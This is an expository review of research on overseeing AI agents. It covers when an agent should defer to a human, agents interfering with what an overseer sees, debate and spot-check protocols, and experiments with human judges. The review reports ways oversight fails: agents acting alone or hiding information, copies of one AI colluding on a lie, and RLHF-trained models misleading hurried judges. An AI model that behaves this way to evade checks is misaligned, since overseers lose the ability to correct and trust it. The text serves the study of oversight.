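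In the paper, the rare faults can be as rare as one likes, provided the stakes rise in proportion, so the agent can go from always asking to almost never asking. But in the billing version, the agent still asks the human whenever she could lose 1,000, and when it acts alone she can lose at most 1. The share of decisions that reach her is therefore a poor measure of her control if a few decisions matter far more than the rest.

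### If the human reads nothing into a request

These results assume that the two sides meet only once, that asking the human doesn't lower the payoff, that she is rational and that both want the same outcome. They also assume that she works out what a request implies. Garber and colleagues also examine the case where she instead approves whatever looks good on her own information. They consider this more realistic, citing experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only a step or two ahead about each other. In the coin example, such a person approves every request, so the payoff falls back from 0.75 to 0.5.

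Giving her more information can now make the outcome worse. Suppose an action is always worth 1 in situation 1, always worth −4 in situation 3, and worth either 2 or −3 in situation 2, depending on something only the agent sees. All the cases are equally likely. If she can't tell situations 1 and 2 apart, she approves in both, because the action is worth 0.25 on average. The agent then asks only when situation 2 would be worth 2, and otherwise switches itself off. The average payoff is 1/2. If she can tell them apart, she refuses in situation 2, where the action is worth −0.5 on average. This avoids the −3 but also loses the 2, so the average payoff falls to 1/3.

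A warehouse example in Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) shows how much harm this can do when asking also takes effort. A robot is about to quickly grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket is collapsing, which its supervisor can't see. A safe grab is worth 430 to her and a dangerous one −840. She thinks 30% of such grabs are dangerous, so she expects this one to be worth 49 on average and would approve it if asked. Asking lowers the payoff by 100. The robot expects her to approve, so it goes ahead without asking, and the load will probably fall.

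If both understood that the robot asks only about dangerous grabs, she would stop it, and the loss would be 100 instead of 840. The robot doesn't know how much she minds accidents, but in Tong's example it should ask if the chance that she would want to stop a dangerous grab is above about 12%. Without that shared understanding, she stops the robot only if she already thinks the chance of danger is above 34%.

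Over repeated rounds she can learn from the accidents. The robot can also make a first request that she will ignore, so that she takes the next one seriously. Tong finds that this is better than never asking if she is likely enough to mind the harm, but doesn't work out the best policy. The robot must also ask about only some of its actions, because an overseer who gets a request for every step learns nothing from the fact that the agent asked.

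The human's time also matters in the original game. The agent gained 4 by waiting, so it should act alone if the time she needs to answer is worth more than 4. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to tasks with many steps. Its agent learns from rewards when to ask, so its willingness to accept oversight doesn't depend on being unsure what the human wants.

### Hiding information to help

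An agent that can't say what it knows may be able to convey it by changing what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies when an agent that shares the human's goals would do this. An action "interferes" with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and left the human better informed.

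For example, suppose a programmer asks an AI agent for a list of available versions of a software package. Only the agent knows which versions are compatible with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that any version she picks will work.

If she knows nothing about how the agent shortened the list, the short list gives her less information than the full one. But if she knows that the agent removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the short list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the agent doesn't reduce her information in this second sense. They also prove that the agent has no need to hide entries if it has no information of its own or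 can send her unlimited messages. In practice, reading messages takes time and she may misunderstand them, so the researchers expect interference to matter even when an agent can write to her.

The same reasoning applies to the 400-word billing report. The head of billing can draw the right conclusion from a missing fact only if she knows how the agent chooses what to include. If she knows that it mentions every repair affecting sales tax, she can conclude from a report that doesn't mention sales tax that no repair affected it. Otherwise she can't tell whether the agent checked.

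Emmons and colleagues find a less comfortable reason for an agent to interfere with what a human sees. Suppose there are two kinds of computer, and a human has to choose between two of the same kind for a job. An agent trying to learn which kind she prefers could make one look like the other kind and watch which she picks. Her choice would rest on false information, but the agent could use what it learned to make many later choices better, without asking her. It wouldn't need to do this if she could tell it her preferences and it could tell her what it knows.

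A third reason is that she makes mistakes. In their example, a user chooses between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. A long manual page gives the exact values. A short summary identifies only the better setting, so a user who reads it expects that setting to be worth 4, the average. The user is more likely to choose wrongly when the two settings are close in value. Under a standard formula for such errors, she chooses a setting worth *v* over one worth 0 with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*v*</sup>). Her average payoff is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

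The difference is small, and it comes from how important each choice looks, not from the effort of reading a long page. With the manual, she gets the low-stakes choice wrong 27% of the time because she can see that little depends on it. With the summary, every choice looks moderately important, and she errs only 2% of the time. But if care takes effort, being careless about small things may be sensible, so the summary may not have helped her.

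Emmons and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a human picks one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers. She sees the first, and the agent sees the second for some of the products. The agent can hide products from her. When the agent saw none of the second numbers, hiding any product lowered the average payoff. The more it saw, the more products it was worth hiding, until hiding more would have wasted too much of what she knew. When she chose almost at random, the agent did best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to making the choice for her.

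### Whether less deference is a fault

If the payoffs describe everything the human cares about, an agent that asks less and achieves more isn't doing anything wrong, but Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs may leave something out. In the file example, she might mind the agent running code on her computer without permission. It does this half the time, and the average payoff rises by 3/4, so she would prefer it always to ask if each unapproved run harms her by more than 1.5. Garber and colleagues also leave open how often their counterintuitive examples arise in practice.

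Before accepting less deference, she should find out whether the agent could tell her more. An agent that asks every time and names the type of code achieves 2, which is better than acting alone and doesn't bypass her. Three messages are also better than two in the billing example. If the missing information fits in a sentence, the agent should add that sentence to its request. But if it depends on most of the million-word log, there is a stronger case for letting the agent act alone on some decisions.

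That case still depends on the agent sharing her goal, which she can't confirm by watching whether it asks. An agent that wanted to avoid a refusal would also act alone, and could give the same reason. If the agent doesn't share her goal, the earlier results on biased agents apply, including the case for limiting what it may do.

She could agree in advance on which kinds of decision the agent may make alone, and check afterwards whether it kept to them. In the file example, she would check only whether the code it ran without asking was legacy code. In the example with three faults, she would have to check that the faults it called common were common, because repairing a rare one without asking could cost her 1,000.

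## Checking a long computation by reading little of it

If the head of billing lets the agent make some decisions alone, she has to check afterwards that it kept to what they agreed. She can't read the whole log, but she may not have to. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a weak checker can verify the work of a powerful but untrusted machine. Some of their results are much more encouraging than the figures on reading speed.

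The obvious method is to inspect steps at random. Suppose the agent took 10,000 steps, three of them were bad, and the overseer inspects 100. Each bad step has a 1% chance of being in her sample, so she misses all three about 0.99³ = 97% of the time. She would have to inspect about 2,060 steps for an even chance of finding at least one, and about 6,320 for a 95% chance.

Spot checks work much better if a mistake has to be widespread to matter. If the agent's conclusion would change only if at least 1% of its steps were wrong, checking 300 random steps would expose a wrong conclusion 95% of the time, however long the log was. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation "robust" if its result stays the same when a small share of the answers it gets from a person or a database are wrong. They prove that an overseer can check a robust computation by testing a few of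 those answers. The agent must also prove that it asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly, but a program can check that proof because it is mathematical.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the answers come from people, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a single judgement isn't worth much. But their opening example is a legal contract in which every passage has to be right, so it isn't robust. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind works for every computation. The overseer has to check every answer if the result depends on all of them.

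### A rival that points to the bad step

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. A second system could read the log and point to one of the three bad steps, using only 14 bits to identify it among the 10,000. The head of billing would then have to inspect one step instead of thousands.

A rival can also find omissions, for example by naming a customer the agent wrongly left off the refund list.

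*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little the judge has to read. It defines the "debate query complexity" of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate, that the judge must read for the honest side to always win, whatever the other side does.

They represent a long computation as a circuit, which is a network of gates. Each gate takes two bits and produces one by a simple rule, such as AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. Suppose the agent claims that the circuit's final output is 0. It writes down the output of every gate. The rival then either accepts this or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, the output the agent wrote for it and its two inputs, and applies the rule. In a circuit with *s* gates, the gate's number takes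 log<sub>2</sub> *s* bits and the three values take one bit each, so she reads

$$\log_2 s + 3 \text{ bits}.$$

For a circuit with 2<sup>30</sup> (about a billion) gates, that is 33 bits. At ten bits a second, she would need 3.3 seconds to read them, compared with 3.4 years to read the output of every gate.

To see why this works, suppose the true output is 1, so the agent's claim is false. If the agent wrote 0 for the final gate, at least one value is wrong. The first wrong value, counting from the inputs, belongs to a gate whose own inputs are right, so it breaks that gate's rule and the rival can name that gate. If the agent wrote correct values throughout, they end in 1, and the rival can point to the final gate. An honest agent is safe because every gate in a correct computation passes the test.

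The judge must already know some things that the 33 bits don't include. To check gate number 742,318,006, she needs to know which rule it should follow and which two gates feed into it. The proof assumes that everyone knows the circuit. She can look this up for a computer program, but for an agent's three-day search for a billing fault, she would have to know what the agent should have done at each point given what it had found so far, and there may be no agreed rule for that.

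### How the reading grows with the problem

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also identify exactly which problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. These problems form a class called PSPACE/poly. Roughly, a computer can solve them using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, though it may take an enormous amount of time. The "/poly" means that the computer may also use notes whose length is limited in the same way, and which must be the same for all inputs of a given length. The class includes working out who can force a win in many board games on large boards, which probably takes far too long for any computer.

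Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already shown that debate can settle problems that need only a reasonable amount of memory, if the judge does a moderate amount of calculation at the end. In the newer proof, the agent also writes out the judge's calculation, and the rival disputes one step of it. If that calculation would take a trillion logic gates, the judge now reads 43 bits.

The paper concludes that a judge needs "only around 20 queries" for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. This is too optimistic as a general figure, because the theorem allows any fixed multiple of the input length's logarithm, and the multiple depends on the problem. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, which is the minimum for a problem in which every bit of the input can affect the answer. The judge chooses each bit based on what she has already read, so there are two possibilities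 for her second bit, four for her third, and so on. If she reads ℓ bits, she can look in at most 2<sup>ℓ</sup> − 1 different places across all the ways the debate might go. Those places must include all *n* bits of the input, or she would sometimes get the answer wrong, so ℓ must be at least about log<sub>2</sub> *n*. Choosing at random what to read can't reduce this by more than three bits, even if she accepts being wrong a third of the time.

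### What the rival, the task and the judge have to be like

These theorems assume both AI systems have unlimited computing power, so the rival always finds the flaw if there is one. A real rival will miss some flaws, and when it does, the judge accepts a wrong answer. But a rival that found a bad step only half the time would still do far better than the 3% she managed with 100 random checks.

But the rival also has to try to find faults. Chen and colleagues write that debate assumes that the two systems have the right incentives, that they are equally able, and that one of them is truthful. They find the last assumption particularly worrying. It depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, as the 2018 proposal acknowledged. If the rival is a copy of the billing agent, it may overlook the same faults or also favor a short refund list, and then the head of billing can conclude very little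 from its silence.

The task has to split into steps that someone can judge separately. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first system traces through the function to defend it. The reviewer disputes one line of the trace, which calls a library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented. A person can now settle the argument by looking up the version number, without understanding the program.

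A complaint that the agent stopped looking too soon is harder to reduce to a dispute over one line of the log. Every step may be correct, and the judge has to decide whether the steps add up to a thorough search.

Finally, the judge has to be right about the step she is shown. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) lists this reliance on a correct and unbiased judge as one of the main limitations of debate. The judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether she will be right, because one of the debaters chooses the step. If she misjudges one step in a thousand, she would get about ten wrong in a log of 10,000, and a dishonest rival needs only one of them to defeat an honest agent. In mathematics, a program can sometimes judge the step instead. The next section covers how well people judge.

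### Flaws that nobody can find

A rival with limited computing power faces a worse problem, because it may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to say where. Researchers call such arguments "obfuscated arguments", and Beth Barnes described them in 2020 after they appeared in debate experiments.

The standard example concerns prime numbers. A quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its divisors. Suppose the number is the product of two large primes, but the agent claims that it is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a divisor, other than 1, no larger than its square root, so the agent divides the possible divisors up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor. Exactly one of the ten claims is false. The rival knows this from the quick test, but it can't tell which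 one. If it guesses, it will probably pick a true claim. If it picks the false one, the agent can split that range into ten more.

If the rival fails to find an error, the judge can't conclude that the agent is right. But she also can't let the rival win just by insisting that one exists, because a dishonest rival could say that about any long argument.

One solution is to make the agent write out its whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras showed in 2024 that an honest debater of limited power can then always win. The drawback is the argument's length. In the software example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. For the prime number, the argument would have to include more divisions than any computer could carry out.

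The billing log is a much easier case, because the agent has already written it and a million words isn't much for another AI system to read. If the bad step is visible in the log, a capable rival should often find it. Obfuscation matters more when the agent defends its work with claims that neither system has time to work through.

### Asking for probabilities instead of an error

In the 2026 paper on obfuscation, the agent still breaks its argument into subclaims, but the rival only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. The agent then picks a subclaim whose estimate it says is too high or too low, and the two repeat this with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. The agent earns more if the rival's first estimate favoured its original answer. After that, it earns a reward only for correctly saying whether the rival's estimate was too high or too low, and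 the reward grows with the size of the error.

In the prime example, the rival can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. It then gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, but gives the whole argument a 0% chance. The agent doesn't know where the divisor is either, so it will probably pick a true claim, and the rival's estimate is then off by only 10 percentage points. If the agent splits that claim's range into ten smaller ones, the next estimate is off by about one point. The agent therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that neither of them can find.

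But a rival could give the same estimates even if all ten claims were true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest agent only if its argument is "stable". Suppose each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance that such errors change the conclusion is at most ρε. For a conclusion that needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10, but for one that needs a majority of published studies and is supported by two-thirds of them, ρ is only 4. Overturning that majority would require a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, to fail. If supporting studies fail at an average rate of ε, at least a quarter of them fail at once no more than 4ε of the time.

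If the agent is right but has only fragile arguments, it loses. That mistake is on the safe side, since an honest rival can still win on average against a false argument that is fragile. The agent needs only one stable argument, though, and can look for one. To show that a number is prime, for instance, it could use the quick test instead of a list of ranges.

The protocol also requires only moderately more work from the rival than from the agent, as long as the agent makes few subclaims at a time. The bound on the rival's effort contains the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split, so the factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. The rival doesn't need the general method for a pattern as simple as the one above. The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three new co-authors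 found and corrected the error.

### Back to spot checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with simpler true-or-false labels, which the agent gives to each subclaim. If the rival shows that the conclusion depends too much on a few subclaims, the agent loses at once. Otherwise, the rival picks a subclaim at random, with the more important ones more likely to be picked, and the debate continues with that one.

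Suppose an agent claims that most of 99 published papers support a certain statistical method. The chance of catching a false conclusion depends on how many of its subclaims would have to be false:

| What the agent claims | False subclaims needed to overturn it | Chance that a random pick finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the method | at least 17 of 66 | at least 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the method | at least 1 of 50 | at least 2% |
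| None of 10,000 steps deleted a customer record | at least 1 of 10,000 | at least 0.01% |

The rival only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims; it doesn't have to know which of them are false. In these cases the sensitivity measure, again called ρ, is one divided by the chance in the last column. Li and colleagues show that it amounts to stability in the earlier protocol.

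If the argument has *d* layers, each with a sensitivity of at most ρ, one debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. With ρ = 4 and three layers, that is 1 in 64, so 191 debates are enough for a 95% chance of exposing it. That takes 191 human judgements, whereas checking every claim at the bottom would take 970,299 if each claim split into 99. But only one judgement is needed when the rival can find the flaw.

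This protocol has stronger guarantees than the one with probabilities. It protects the judge on each question, whereas the earlier one does so only on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, the rival's winning strategy depends on the agent's, which Li and colleagues expect to make training less stable.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better for arguments this sensitive if the only way to learn what a person would decide is to ask her. In the example with three layers, being right 95% of the time requires at least 58 questions in the worst case, including those the rival asks while looking for a flaw. A rival that can predict her judgements could therefore make most of the spot checks itself and bring her only the false claim.

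Sampling is hopeless for the last row of the table. Many of the claims an overseer cares about most have this form, because she wants to know that an agent never did something, not just that it rarely did. She can't replace these claims with a majority vote among the steps, so she still needs a rival that can find the bad step or limits that make it impossible.

### Why reaching agreement takes more than checking

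A rival must know what the overseer objects to before it can find a step she would object to. Nayebi studies how much communication people and AI systems need to agree on many goals at once.

In this model there are *N* parties and *M* goals. How well each goal is met depends on which of *D* possible states the world is in, and gets a score from 0 to 1. The parties start with different beliefs and different information about the state, and exchange messages. They agree when their expected scores for every goal are within ε of one another, with high probability. In the worst case, they have to exchange at least

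$$\text{a constant} \times M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon) \text{ bits},$$

even if they are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and never lie.

The formula shows how the amount grows but not how large it is, because the constant isn't specified. If the constant were 1, two parties who wanted to agree to within 1% would need about 27 bits for each goal. At ten bits a second, 1,000 goals would take 44 minutes and a million would take a month without a break.

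Some ways of reaching agreement take much more. If each message changes beliefs only gradually, and the parties use a particular method to reconcile their starting beliefs, the minimum becomes proportional to

$$M N^2\,\big[D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\big],$$

where ν measures how far apart those beliefs were. *D* can be huge, since twenty yes-or-no facts already give about a million states. Reconciling the starting beliefs is what makes the number of states matter. In Nayebi's own procedure, once the parties share them, the number of further messages needed doesn't depend on *D*.

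These worst-case results show that some sets of goals and beliefs are this hard to reconcile, but those behind a company's refund policy may not be. The paper also includes a calculation that two parties with limited computing power could need more operations than there are atoms in the universe to agree on a single goal. That figure is an upper bound for one procedure, so it doesn't rule out a much faster one.

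The paper also shows that, as with spot checks, two parties who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can start to resolve a difference of only ν. A disagreement about something that happens once in 10,000 cases could take about 10,000 samples. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is inevitable when there are very many possible states, and that oversight should concentrate on the cases that matter most for safety. The result supports this advice better than it supports the claim of inevitability, because it shows that sampling can miss rare cases, but whether an agent exploits them depends on the agent.

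The lower bounds on agreement don't contradict the 33 bits, because the judge in that debate wants the answer to one question, and everyone already knows what would make the answer right. Suppose there are 1,000 claims, each resting on a computation with a billion gates. A single debate can settle whether all of them are true with 43 bits, since the rival has to find only one bad gate. But the judge needs at least 1,000 bits to learn which claims are true, because each one could be true or false.

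In both cases, she hasn't told the rival what she wants. In the refund example, the agent gave former customers $10 extra when she thought they should get $30. A rival that knew her view could point this out in a sentence, but a rival that didn't know it could check all 2,100 refunds against the agent's rule and find nothing wrong.

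## Experiments with people who judge work they cannot read in full

Even if a rival knows what the overseer wants, the overseer still has to judge the step it brings her. Before that, she has to decide whether to make the decision herself. Researchers have tested how well people do both in experiments where someone has information the participant can't see. The researchers know the right answer, so they can count the participant's mistakes.

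### Whether managers delegate when they should

In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), 466 people at the University of Amsterdam played a game for money as managers or workers. The manager needs to pick project A, B or C, but only the worker knows which of four states the company is in. In each of the first three states, they both want the same project. In the fourth, the manager wants A, the worker wants C, and B is a compromise. The table shows the points each earns, with the manager's first.

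| State | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 4 (conflict) | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

The manager can keep the decision and receive a message from the worker, such as "The state is 2" or "I recommend project B", or she can rule out any projects she doesn't want and let him choose from the rest. The chance of conflict was 25%, 40% or 60%, depending on the session. Everyone played 20 rounds with messages and 20 with delegation, each time with a new random partner, before the managers could choose between the two.

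If the worker always picks what is best for him, the manager's average payoff from delegating is:

| Chance of conflict | Worker may pick any project | Worker may pick A or B | Worker must pick A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 72.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| 40% | 60.0 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| 60% | 43.3 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

So the manager should allow more freedom when conflict is less likely, and managers did. When they had to delegate, they left all three projects open in 66% of decisions at a 25% chance of conflict, and two open in 64% of decisions at a 40% chance. At a 60% chance they allowed too much freedom, limiting the worker to a single project in only 42% of decisions.

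When managers could choose whether to delegate, they mostly kept the decision. They delegated in 37% of rounds when the chance of conflict was 25%, 35% when it was 40% and 29% when it was 60%, but these differences could be random. In some later rounds managers could no longer rule out projects, and delegation fell to 15% when the chance of conflict was 40% and 6% when it was 60%.

Dessein's result, which suggests that this is too little delegation at least where conflict was unlikely, assumes that the overseer knows the agent's bias. Here the bias depends on a state that only the worker sees, and the game has more than one equilibrium. In one, a worker in the conflict state sometimes claims that the state is 2 and sometimes that it is 3, and a manager who hears "3" sometimes picks C and sometimes A. Under the payoffs above, this gives the manager an expected 74.1 points at a 25% chance of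 conflict and 75.3 at 40%, slightly more than the best form of delegation. If both people expect to play this way, the manager is right to keep the decision.

The managers' earnings don't show that they were wrong either. When the researchers chose the arrangement, managers earned significantly more from messages than from delegation at a 40% chance of conflict, and about the same at the other two levels. At 60%, managers in either arrangement would have earned more by ignoring the worker and always picking A.

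### When workers told the truth

Workers were almost always truthful when their interests matched the manager's. When their interests conflicted, they admitted the conflict or declined to give information in only 2% of cases, rising to 7% and then 12% as conflict became more likely. Otherwise, they nearly always misled the manager. If conflict has a 25% chance, a worker who lies only when interests conflict is still truthful three-quarters of the time, so his record looks fairly good even though he lies when the manager most needs the truth.

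How much workers lied in a separate game barely predicted whether they lied in the conflict state. In that game, each worker learned a number from 1 to 6 and earned more for reporting a higher one. About a third always reported the true number, even though they earned less by doing so.

The kind of message workers could send made some difference. At a 40% chance of conflict, workers who could only make statements about the state were open about the conflict 15.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% of the time for those who could only recommend a project. The difference wasn't significant at a 60% chance of conflict. People may find it easier to give self-serving advice than to state something false. An overseer could therefore ask an agent for facts before asking for a recommendation, although an AI system may not share people's reluctance.

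It isn't surprising that workers are honest when interests match, if a few managers believe them. Suppose the state is 2 and most managers would pick A whatever the worker says. He still gains by reporting 2, because a trusting manager will then pick B, which is best for both. So a few trusting managers can keep everyone's messages informative. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, also found that most truthful reports were in the sender's interest, given what he believed about the other player. If honesty depends on such beliefs, we can learn little from experiments with people about how honest an AI agent will be, since its beliefs about its overseer may be quite different.

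In an earlier and sharper test of theory, *Authority and communication in the laboratory* (Lai and Lim, 2012) compared two games in which managers could delegate fully or not at all. In the first, the worker's favourite action was the manager's least favourite, but they agreed about the other three. Managers almost always kept the decision and workers told the truth, as theory predicts. In the second, the worker had a reason to make the same claim whatever he knew, so in theory his message was worthless and the manager should have delegated. Managers usually delegated, but a noticeable share kept control, expecting workers to reveal something anyway, and some workers did.

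Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016), in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*, point out that the first game didn't let the manager rule out the worker's favourite action. With that option, delegating would have been exactly as good as listening to the worker. So a manager's choice to keep the decision in that game doesn't show that people prefer advice to delegation when they can set limits.

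### Managers who misread good reports

Brandts and Cooper (2025), in *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*, found that people often don't make the best use of what an agent tells them, as an overseer would in theory. They put a manager and two agents together for 18 rounds. Only the agents knew which of five situations they were in. Everyone gained if the agents acted alike, but the agents had opposite preferences about what to do. One safe action did moderately well on average and could be chosen without knowing the situation.

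When the manager chose the actions and the agents could only send fixed messages, their messages were true 58% of the time, compared with 20% if they had carried no information. Yet the groups earned no more than they would have by taking the safe action every round, because the managers used the messages poorly. When the two agents sent the same message, it was true 98% of the time, but managers failed to act on it in 18% of those cases. Following the agents when they agreed and otherwise taking the safe action would have captured 24% of the possible gain over always playing safe. Managers didn't get much better at using the messages with practice.

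Groups did better when agents could chat freely with the manager. An agent lied about the situation in only 3.4% of conversations, and the groups achieved 44% of the possible gain. Brandts and Cooper then tried fixed messages with some of the features of chat, but these reduced lying by less than half as much as chat did. They don't know why chatting makes people more honest, so there is no particular reason to expect that writing in full sentences would make an AI agent more honest.

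The 98% figure is more useful to an overseer because it depends on incentives. The two agents had opposite goals, so they had little reason to agree on a lie. Two copies of the same AI system might well have a reason to do so.

### An AI that advises or acts

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested the choice with an AI system as the agent. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade and the others accepted or declined. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. As an advisor, the model suggested a move; as a coach, it commented on the player's own move; and as a delegate, it moved for the player. Players could always ignore the AI and play by themselves.

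The AI's proposals were better than people's in all three games, but 44% of participants preferred the advisor and only 19% preferred the delegate. Groups earned significantly more in total only when they had access to the delegate. People with an advisor or coach changed or ignored many of the AI's proposals.

Much of the benefit of delegating went to other players. Those who weren't using the AI gained 21.6% when others delegated, while the evidence that delegating helped the person who did it is only suggestive. A player who cared about her own earnings therefore didn't clearly lose much by keeping control, and her choice may not show an attachment to control. Her agent was also good at a well-defined task and had no obvious interests of its own, whereas the head of billing has to guess at both an agent's ability and its interests.

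### Recent tests of debate with human judges

The second group of experiments tests whether the person making the decision can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. About half the participants in each condition started with a mistaken general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

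Each participant first chose between the two statements. Some then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The full debate was at most 600 words, or two and a half minutes at an ordinary reading speed. Others had a "consultancy", in which a single copy argued for one statement, possibly the false one, and answered their questions. All the participants then chose again.

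Accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%. It barely changed after a consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The evidence from this comparison is weaker than it looks. The debate group scored worse than guessing at the start, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differed by nine percentage points. We infer from the percentages that the debate group had 92 judges and the consultancy group had 80, and we calculate that groups of this size would differ by that much by chance about a quarter of the time. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than guessing.

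Judges were right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all answers after the debate were correct, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of answers met that threshold, so an overseer who acted only on confident verdicts would leave most cases undecided and still get a quarter of the decided ones wrong.

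Combining separate judgements by vote raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and giving more weight to confident judges raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion didn't help: when groups of two to four people discussed the question for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A company that wants a second opinion might do better to collect it before its reviewers talk to each other, but every extra vote takes up another person's time.

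Many debate experiments replace the human judges with AI models for convenience, but Carro and colleagues got inconsistent results from model judges. With no beliefs planted in advance, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. An experiment with a model as the judge is therefore weak evidence about what people would do.

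An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also recruited judges with opposing beliefs. It used 121 claims about COVID-19 and found that debate helped the judges assess them.

An AI system can also help judges without a debate. In one of the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people researched online whether long answers by GPT-4 were correct, and some also got guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. *Confirmation bias* concludes that it is hard to help judges who can see the output of a system that is usually right. The head of billing is in that situation, where the anchoring described earlier would also do most harm.

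### Debates about a story the judge can't see

Earlier experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Only the debaters could read the passage, so the judge was much like an overseer who hasn't read the log.

In an early study from 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't make judges any more accurate, according to Carro and colleagues. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debates did help when people argued both sides. The table lists these results alongside the newer ones.

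| Questions | Who argued | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden story (2023) | Two people, on opposite sides | 84% |
| | One person | 74% |
| | Two AI systems, on opposite sides | 78% |
| | One AI system | 80% |
| Science and technology (2026) | Two AI systems, on opposite sides | 58% (41% before) |
| | One AI system | 49% (51% before) |

A person who argued alone for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. If half of the solo arguments were for the wrong answer, the judge must have been right about 88% of the time when the argument was honest. The danger of relying on a single adviser is that the judge has no good way to tell whether the adviser is honest.

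The AI systems of 2023 didn't show the same benefit from an opponent, for two reasons. They were poor at arguing for wrong answers, so judges did well even when a system argued alone. The systems were also poor at finding evidence. They quoted the story less than half as often as people did, and 35% of what they quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% when people debated.

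By 2024 the debaters had improved. Khan and colleagues again hid the text from the judges, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) notes that this training helped human judges as well as AI ones, even though it rewarded the debaters only for persuading and never gave them the right answers.

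### Training against a hurried judge

Persuasiveness had the opposite effect when nobody argued back. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a QuALITY question or a programming problem was correct, and compared the model before and after this training.

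The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted (their false positive rate) rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Nobody intended to make the model deceptive. It learned to produce whatever people approved, and hurried judges approve wrong answers that look right as readily as right ones.

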